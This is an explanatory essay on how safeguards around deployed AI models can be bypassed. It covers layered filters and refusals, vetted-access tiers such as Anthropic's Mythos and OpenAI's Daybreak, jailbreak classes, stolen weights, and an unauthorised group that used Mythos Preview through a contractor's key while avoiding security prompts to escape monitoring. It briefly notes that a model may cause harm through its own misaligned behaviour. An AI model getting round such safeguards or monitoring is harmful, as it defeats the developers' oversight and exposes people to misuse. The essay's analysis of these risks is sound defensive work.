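# How the Safeguards on a Deployed AI Model Can Be Bypassed: Privileged Access, Internal Use, Agent Scaffolds and Modified Open-Weight Copies

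## What stands between a model's abilities and its users

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a base model with a broad stock of information (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Developers then refine this model in post-training by rewarding the outputs they want, including those that decline to help with dangerous requests, and penalising the ones they do not.

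Almost everyone outside the developer uses a model through a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window, web access and content filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Several of the added parts are safeguards, which restrict a model's harmful abilities. So a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls and reaches customers over the internet, can usually do more than its customers see. People can reach these other abilities in four ways: through special permission from the developer, work inside the developer's company, software that turns the model into an agent, and modified copies of models whose weights anyone can download.

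### The layers around a hosted model

The account check happens before a user types anything. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies identity at sign-up, which makes it hard for people it has banned to return under a new name. A developer can also make later safeguards stricter for some accounts than for others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that it applies to accounts it rates as higher-risk.

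The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the user's words. Because it is only text, a user can try to persuade the model to ignore it. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra followed the higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time.

An input filter then screens the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by harvesting its answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those sessions were harmless, as Anthropic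 knew they would be. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign as a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past a classifier gets answers to those requests and not to dangerous ones.

If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which has learned in training to refuse some requests. This trained refusal is part of the model's weights. OpenAI tested this layer alone, with the production filters off, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Astra refused to give unsafe help on 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cybersecurity ones, compared with 5.8% and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the attackers had practised on older models, though half the prompts came from an attacker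 whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data.

The output filter checks what the model writes. Astra's has two tiers. A fast classifier looks for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content and passes anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If these resemble the activations that precede harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen during a second check. This filter works while the model is still writing, so the layers don't run strictly in sequence.

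Developers also monitor use after the fact to catch misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and comparable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper also reports the worst cases to the police and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found attacks.

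Each of these layers misses some attacks, and developers count on the next one to catch what got through, an approach called defence in depth. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, provided that their misses are unrelated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this condition on a stack of seven safeguards. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same attack twice against a model with no defences and measured how far the two runs agreed on which harmful behaviours they obtained. The agreement was 0.620, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded it. The safeguards did fail together, but about as much as two runs against no safeguard at all. Differences in how hard the behaviours were to obtain explained 71% or 83% of the overlap, depending on the statistical method. When the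 safeguards were given the same inputs, four of the seven passed along the undefended model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt.

The paper recommends testing the whole stack together, since separate scores for each layer cannot simply be multiplied. Developers do some of this. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of the model. That configuration refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

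### Holding an ability back or leaving it out

The layers described so far leave the model's abilities in place and stop users from getting at them. A developer can also try to keep the model from having a dangerous ability at all, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this approach capability limitation and lists two further methods that are still experimental. They are unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge after training, and distillation into specialised models that learn one field but not a dangerous related one.

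Trained refusal is a gate on a model's abilities, even though it is inside the weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering its underlying capabilities, and a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. A model that had never learned a subject would not acquire it from so few examples. Bengio and colleagues separate safeguards by whether they are inside or outside the weights, which suits some purposes but does not distinguish an ability the model lacks from one it has been trained to withhold.

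Shaping has problems too. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so removing it makes the model worse at medicine or network security. The model may still piece a dangerous ability together from harmless material, or a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. According to the Forum, modest retraining may undo unlearning, and developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment. In practice, those measures are gates.

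*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a general argument. It starts from least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each request should get only the minimum access it needs. Deployed language models break this rule because every customer's request runs through the same full set of weights. A model with weights θ gives output *y* to request *x* with probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*). The system prompt, filters and refusal logic around the model change this to π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability that the customer gets *y*. A good filter can push π close to zero for a harmful answer, but it leaves θ unchanged, so anyone who reaches the model through fewer of those layers gets something closer to *p*.

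Even for customers, the wrapper (a safeguard outside the weights) only lowers the odds of getting a harmful answer. If one harmful answer in a thousand gets past it and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Account bans help partly because they limit the number of attempts. Because the risk grows with repeated attempts, OpenAI also scores Astra more strictly against persistent attackers, counting the model as passing a test of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

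Rauba and colleagues propose to restrict the computation instead of the output. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of weights that multiply the numbers passing through. Their method rewrites each chosen matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order and lets the operator keep only the first *g* of them:

*W*(*g*) = *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> + … + *B*<sub>g</sub>*A*<sub>g</sub>

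Here each *B*<sub>i</sub> is a column of numbers and each *A*<sub>i</sub> is a row. With a low *g*, the matrix can produce only a narrow range of results, all of which remain available at any higher *g*. At the maximum *g*, the model works as before. A separate component chooses *g* based on each request, to keep the average *g* as low as possible while holding answer quality above a target. The paper reports that this can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

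At a low setting, part of the model's computation is switched off, and no clever phrasing can reach it. But the full weights are still on the server and the setting can be raised again, which the method's designers consider an advantage. For an employee who can change the setting, or a thief who copies the weights, the method is just one more safeguard to get past. Whatever picks the setting also has to judge the request, much as an ordinary filter does. The paper's account of the problem seems to me stronger than its solution.

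### What a given user can reach

Reachable capability is what a given person or program can get a model to do. It depends on the model, the safeguards still in place, the tools connected to it, and the user's permissions. The question "what can this model do?" is therefore incomplete, because the weights alone do not determine what a person gets from the model.

Fable 5 shows how much safeguards can change what users can do with the same model. Anthropic released the same underlying model at the same time as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model at that date. In the company's tests of offensive cyber tasks, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers set to block, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around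 the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes two configurations of one model.

OpenAI reports that Astra, under standard access, completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that ask for proof-of-concept exploits, small programs which show that a software flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The low score under standard access therefore mostly reflected restrictions on access rather than a lack of ability. Daybreak Blue did not remove every restriction, however. On a broader set of cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

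An invented example may help distinguish the four ingredients. A woman runs a small museum's website and wrote its ticket-booking form. She asks a model whether the form has a security flaw and how to fix it. Her request is harmless, but a stranger probing someone else's website might use nearly the same words.

She first asks through the public app. Its system prompt instructs the model to give only general security advice, so she gets sensible tips about updates and passwords. Her brother-in-law, a security consultant with approved access, sends the same question and code. His account has no such instruction, so the model points to the faulty line and writes a correction. An engineer at the model's developer sends the same request to the same weights on an internal server without filters, and the answer includes a demonstration that the flaw is real. Finally, the consultant connects his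 account to agent software, which gives the model the website's files and a private test copy of the site. The model finds the flaw, edits the form, checks that bookings still work and returns the repaired page.

The model's weights are the same for all four answers in the museum example. The consultant's permission changed the second answer, the missing filters changed the third, and the tools changed the fourth. With an open-weight model, the user can also modify the weights, which the example does not cover.

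### What counts as a bypass

A bypass, in the sense that covers all four routes, is any arrangement that lets a person or program reach an ability the public interface holds back, without having to defeat that interface. The last condition separates these routes from jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training and draw out harmful help. Someone who writes a jailbreak uses the public interface like any other customer, with all the layers of safeguards running, and the prompt makes those layers fail.

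Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that are probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more precisely as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that rewrites any question so that the model responds as it would under unrestricted access. A perfect universal jailbreak would therefore give a user without special access the same responses that authorised users get from a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

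Jailbreaking a model and avoiding its safeguards altogether can have the same result, but they need different fixes. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding. The classifier is a real fix for this jailbreak, but it has no effect on requests that never pass through it.

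Two cases are hard to fit into the definition. The first is the vetted user, such as the security consultant who has received permission and is using his access for the programme's intended purpose. His approved access still counts as a bypass because it gives him an ability that the public interface withholds. A safety test of that interface would reveal little about what he, or someone who stole his login, could do. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts among trusted users. Although "bypass" sounds like an accusation, here it describes only how someone reaches an ability.

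The other case is a company that tests its own model with the safeguards off. No outsider gains anything, and the test may be the only way to learn what the safeguards block. Internal testing still counts as a bypass because the staff who run the test can use the blocked abilities, and so can the model itself if it has tools, although one could reasonably say that a safeguard meant for customers has not been bypassed when the developer turns it off. OpenAI treats internal use as a risk in its own right. Its rules required safeguards on Astra even for internal use, including encryption of the stored weights and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a run. How much internal testing matters depends on who has access and what the model can reach.

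Under this definition, a subscription with higher usage limits is not a bypass if the same safeguards apply, and neither is a more skilful question that the filters have always allowed.

### How the four routes differ

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily someone can find them. Those criteria suit a technique, but a route around the safeguards is a standing form of access, so it matters more who gains that access, how many people can use it, whether anyone can see them using it, and whether the developer can take it away.

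| Route | Who gains access | How many people | Who can see the use | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special permission | Users the developer has vetted | Few at first, more as programmes grow | Usually the developer | Yes, account by account |
| Use inside the developer | Staff and internal AI agents | Up to the whole company | The company, and outsiders only if it lets them | Yes, if it notices a reason to |
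| Agent software | Anyone who connects a model to tools | Potentially every customer | The developer sees the model's side, not always what the tools do | Yes for a hosted model, no for the software |
| Modified open-weight copies | Anyone who can download and run them | No fixed limit | Often only the user | No |

Even developers who host their own models may see less of how they are used than the table suggests. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions, but some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation. Developers may also choose to see less of what approved users do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may suit people who work with classified material.

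Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether they can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government responded to the Amazon finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of US organisations, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. The public had gone nearly three weeks without access to a model that still worked. Such an order could not have recalled an open-weight model because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a hosting site can delete its own listing but not the copies people have already downloaded.

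## Fewer restrictions for approved users

Privileged access is permission to use a model with some of its safeguards lifted, like the permission the security consultant had in the museum example. An access programme vets the person or organisation making the request, whereas a filter checks the request itself.

### Why better filters don't solve the problem

Developers grant privileged access because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. A filter that checks only the text has to allow both kinds of user or block both.

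Biology has the same difficulty. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, so the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

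*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards frustrated users by stopping some sessions in the middle of a task, and that one observer mocked the model for still refusing basic biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. Fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, dropped by about 85% in biology. Fable 5 then answered most questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug research.

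Further tuning would not have helped these researchers much, because a virologist's legitimate request can have the same wording as a dangerous one. When it does, only information about the person asking can help tell the two requests apart.

### One Anthropic model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which first gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that the first group had about 50 members and that partners had already found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

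When Anthropic enlarged the project in early June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to stop misuse of the model's cyber abilities. The following week it released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after Anthropic had judged such a model too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations. The reversal is easier to understand given that Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and the June filters sacrificed precision for strength.

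Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model. It says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that did not fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. But that percentage is an average over users with very different needs. Suppose that 4 users in 100 work in biology or security and trigger the filter in every session, while the other 96 never do. If everyone uses the model equally often, the overall fallback rate is only 4%, but those four users are switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 every time.

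The name "Mythos" also covers more than one set of permissions. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still on. Outside their approved field, Mythos users can therefore get the same refusals as the public.

In September the 5.1 versions loosened the restrictions on ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, these users could now ask Fable to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. It also said that users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Requests for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to a weaker model.

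The 5.2 releases of 9 November 2026 keep the split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Few tasks in that test touch a restricted subject, so the small gap is weak evidence about security work. The page lists only the Mythos scores for its two cybersecurity tests, 76.3% and 89.6%.

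Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, sets out three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.2, and the lowest is open to individuals with a paid subscription. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, described stricter rules, reporting that only authorised organisations can use the model.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
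|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to test it | Organisations | 25 | None |

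An independent bug hunter with a passport can apply to use a successor to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April, but gets a narrower version than a professional attack-testing team does. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world remain forbidden in every tier, and the programme leaves the biology safeguards in place.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

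OpenAI set out to verify many users from the start. It began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It later added higher levels of verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

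The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the company's general-purpose models, then led by GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red added models that OpenAI trains specially for security work. The newest was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to be better at some specialised tasks and to refuse less.

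To measure the change in refusals, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login check, and counted how often each configuration completed them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing requests.

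Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would complete 15 in the version ordinary customers get and 20 with the system-level filters removed. The other 980 would still fail, mostly because the model itself refuses. These refusals are trained into the weights, so no change to the account can remove them. OpenAI had to change the weights to raise the number of completions from 20 to 950.

The filters had almost nothing left to catch on this set because Sol refused nearly everything anyway, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. Filters exist to catch requests such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a refusal. Without filters, Sol failed to refuse 41% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests. On milder requests for proof-of-concept exploits, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 2.4% to 92% under Daybreak Blue, almost entirely because of the permission. The layer that holds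 an ability back therefore depends on what the user asks for and how.

Sol declines almost every request on OpenAI's list but can develop exploits in a benchmark, so the 2.0% does not measure its skill. On ExploitBench, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol under Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard limit of 300 steps.

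That result also helps with the biggest weakness of the comparison, which is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for both skill and willingness, so either could explain the jump to 95.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one exploit-writing benchmark and at judging the severity of new flaws. It lost on ExploitBench and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes the second loss to its shorter reports. Such uneven gains in skill are unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 95% on their own, so most of the rise probably comes from greater willingness.

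The test has other limits. The company designed it, ran it on its own models and did not publish the number of requests, so an outsider cannot tell whether the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is more than chance. In a set of 200 requests, that difference would be a single request. The test also counts completed requests, not harm. A completed answer may contain code that fails, or it may go to a security tester whose client paid for the attack. The 95.0% shows that the trained refusals had largely gone, but not how much damage a malicious user could do with the answers.

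Unlike Mythos, the "Cyber" models are separate sets of weights, so even if OpenAI closes a customer's account, the low-refusal model remains on its servers and the company has to guard it. Someone who stole those weights would not need to undo the refusals.

### Who can use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals

Daybreak became stricter as the models improved. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue members.

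For the newest version, Blue membership alone no longer makes a difference. OpenAI's current help page gives these rules:

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
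| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is for approved businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore normally gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. In an approved organisation, reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for specific people or projects, and the user has to turn them on for each request. Members may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. Some safeguards still apply under Red.

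### What the checks can establish

When a developer lifts a safeguard for approved users, it relies more on controls on the users themselves, which don't check for the same things as a filter. An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend to do. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds these. The check makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a name.

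Professional evidence is slightly more informative. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. An in-house team must show that it has an established security programme and that someone in authority approves each test in advance. This evidence shows that the applicants do security work and have a reputation to lose. However, it also selects for people who know how to break into systems, and a dishonest tester would have the same certificates as an honest one.

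Hardware security keys address a separate risk, that someone else will use an approved account. The key is a small physical device that the user must have when logging in. OpenAI has required one for every individual Daybreak account since 1 September 2026. It stops a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop the approved user from misusing the model. Anthropic also makes organisations replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so that a stolen code soon stops working. From 15 December it will no longer accept API keys for Defense Access.

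Monitoring comes closest to revealing intent because it tracks what a user does over time. An analyst who studies one company's code for months looks different from someone who tries the same flaw against forty unrelated companies. But the record often doesn't show whether the user had permission. A penetration test and a criminal intrusion can involve the same steps in the same order, and the difference may be a contract that is never given to the model. Monitoring also takes time to detect a pattern, and by then the user may already have what they wanted.

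Developers don't always keep the records. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, but customers with an existing exemption can use the programme internally with no data retention. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Anthropic is now introducing, runs automated checks on data that stays with the customer, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work, but if the customer is misusing the model, the staff who first review a warning may be the ones who caused it.

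Legal attestations are signed promises, for instance to test only systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Someone planning a crime will sign one anyway. Attestations still have some value when the signer is a company with assets and clients, because a breach exposes the company to a lawsuit and gives the developer clear grounds to remove its access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

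Together, these checks can make misuse rarer and easier to trace, and they make the consequences of getting caught more serious. But the developer still has to rely on judging users' character, which it has little means of doing. The checks also cover only people who go through them, and unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards can also do harm through its own misaligned behaviour, with no malicious user involved, although it says GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Identity checks on customers don't prevent this kind of harm, so OpenAI urges members to run the model in an isolated environment and to use a mode that reviews any action needing extra permissions before the model carries it out.

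### A short list or a wide one

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on how many people should have this access. When OpenAI announced its plan for thousands of verified users, only about 40 organisations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by Axios' count. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, speaking of cybersecurity.

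The argument for approving only a few users is that if one model finds flaws much faster than anything attackers have, its developer can give the maintainers of the most important software a head start. Each additional account shortens that head start because the account could leak or its holder could turn hostile. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 flaws in its first months, which suggests that a small group can find many, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Some security experts also told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit.

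The risk of misuse grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each organisation has one chance in a thousand of having a malicious user or losing control of its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 4% with 40 organisations, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real failures would not be independent, but the chance would rise in a similar way at any fixed rate. A programme with thousands of members has to assume that some will misuse their access, and plan how to catch them.

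OpenAI argued for broad access on the grounds that the head start would be brief whatever anyone did. It expected many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon. Attackers would then have similar tools, and organisations left off the list would be unprepared for attacks. Compared with a large software firm, a town's water company has fewer security staff and is less likely to be on a list of 40 organisations.

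The companies that decide who gets access also earn money from those they admit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, in an industry where access to a model had become a competitive advantage. Governments now take part in some of these decisions. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. A hospital in another country might reasonably ask why its defences should depend on the US government's approval.

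Anthropic has since tried to give defenders the benefit of Claude Mythos without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos and so can't ask it for an exploit. This reaches many more defenders at lower risk, provided that customers scan only code they own, because a list of flaws in somebody else's software would be useful to an attacker even without the exploits.

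By late 2026 the two companies had partly swapped approaches. Anthropic, which began with a few dozen partners, accepts applications from individuals for a defensive version of its strongest model. OpenAI, which objected to picking winners, offers GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals only under Daybreak Red, which individuals normally can't join. Both now give many users access for defensive work and few users access for offensive work, which is more dangerous. This seems better than either company's original approach, because a failure in the larger group exposes less. The weak point is the boundary between the tiers, because confirming that a flaw is real is defensive work but can require much of what an attacker needs to know.

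## Unauthorised access and unfiltered contractor access

Identity checks and signed promises apply to people who ask for access, but some people get it without asking. The developer's records may not show who has access or how much they have, because they cover only the people it approved and the filters it believes are running.

The security consultant from the museum example has an approved account. If an acquaintance uses his login, an outsider is using access granted to someone else. If the consultant's own requests skip a filter that the developer thinks is on, he is an authorised user with more access than anyone decided to give him. A thief who copies the model's weights from the developer's servers can use the model without an account.

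| Case | Filters | Trained refusal | What the developer can see | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with someone else's permission | Whatever applies to the permission's owner | In place | The use, under the wrong name | The developer closes the account |
| Authorised worker with unfiltered traffic | Some or all off | In place | The use, if it keeps and reads the records | The developer turns the filter on |
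| Stolen weights | None | In place until the thief trains it away | Nothing | The developer can't end it |

### The group that used Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits.

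A handful of people outside those organisations were using it the same day. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg reported on 21 April, two weeks after the launch, that the group had used the model continuously and still had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

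The group reportedly did very little with the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that members gave it simple tasks, such as making websites, and avoided security prompts because they didn't want Anthropic to notice them. This was a sensible precaution because misuse monitoring mostly looks for dangerous requests, and an unauthorised user who asks for a web page looks the same as an authorised one.

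Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments. It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

In August Anthropic published a fuller account of what is probably the same event. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose staff produce and grade training material, had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The dates and the involvement of vendors fit the press reports, but neither Anthropic's account nor the coverage of it mentions the Discord group, so the match is an inference.

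If the two events are the same, the group had access to a restricted model that also lacked some of its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran in that vendor environment without its blocking biology classifiers. An outsider who uses someone else's permission also gets every exemption attached to it, including any the developer has forgotten.

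Several points remain unconfirmed. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* relayed a report that the vendor involved was unclear. The number of people who used the model is also unclear. The account of harmless websites came from press reports about a group with a motive to appear harmless, although Anthropic later reviewed the logs of the contractor incident and judged the risk low.

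The blogger thezvi (2026) agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nobody was likely to have used the access for biological weapons, but worried more about distillation, which here means training a copy of a model on its answers. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack includes roughly 10,000 transcripts. Over two weeks that is about 700 a day, far more than a few hobbyists would type by hand but easy for a program with an API key. Logs would be better evidence of whether this happened than the group's description of itself.

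David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had permitted access. He also concluded that China must already have the model if a random online forum did. That doesn't follow, since the forum had help from a contractor and a foreign intelligence service may not have had similar help. His figure of thousands is also a guess, but the list of about 50 organisations can make access seem more limited than it was, since each organisation could have let in many employees.

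### Eleven months without biology filters

Unlike the Discord group, a far larger number of people had Anthropic's permission to use its models, and for nearly a year their conversations did not go through a filter that Anthropic considered essential.

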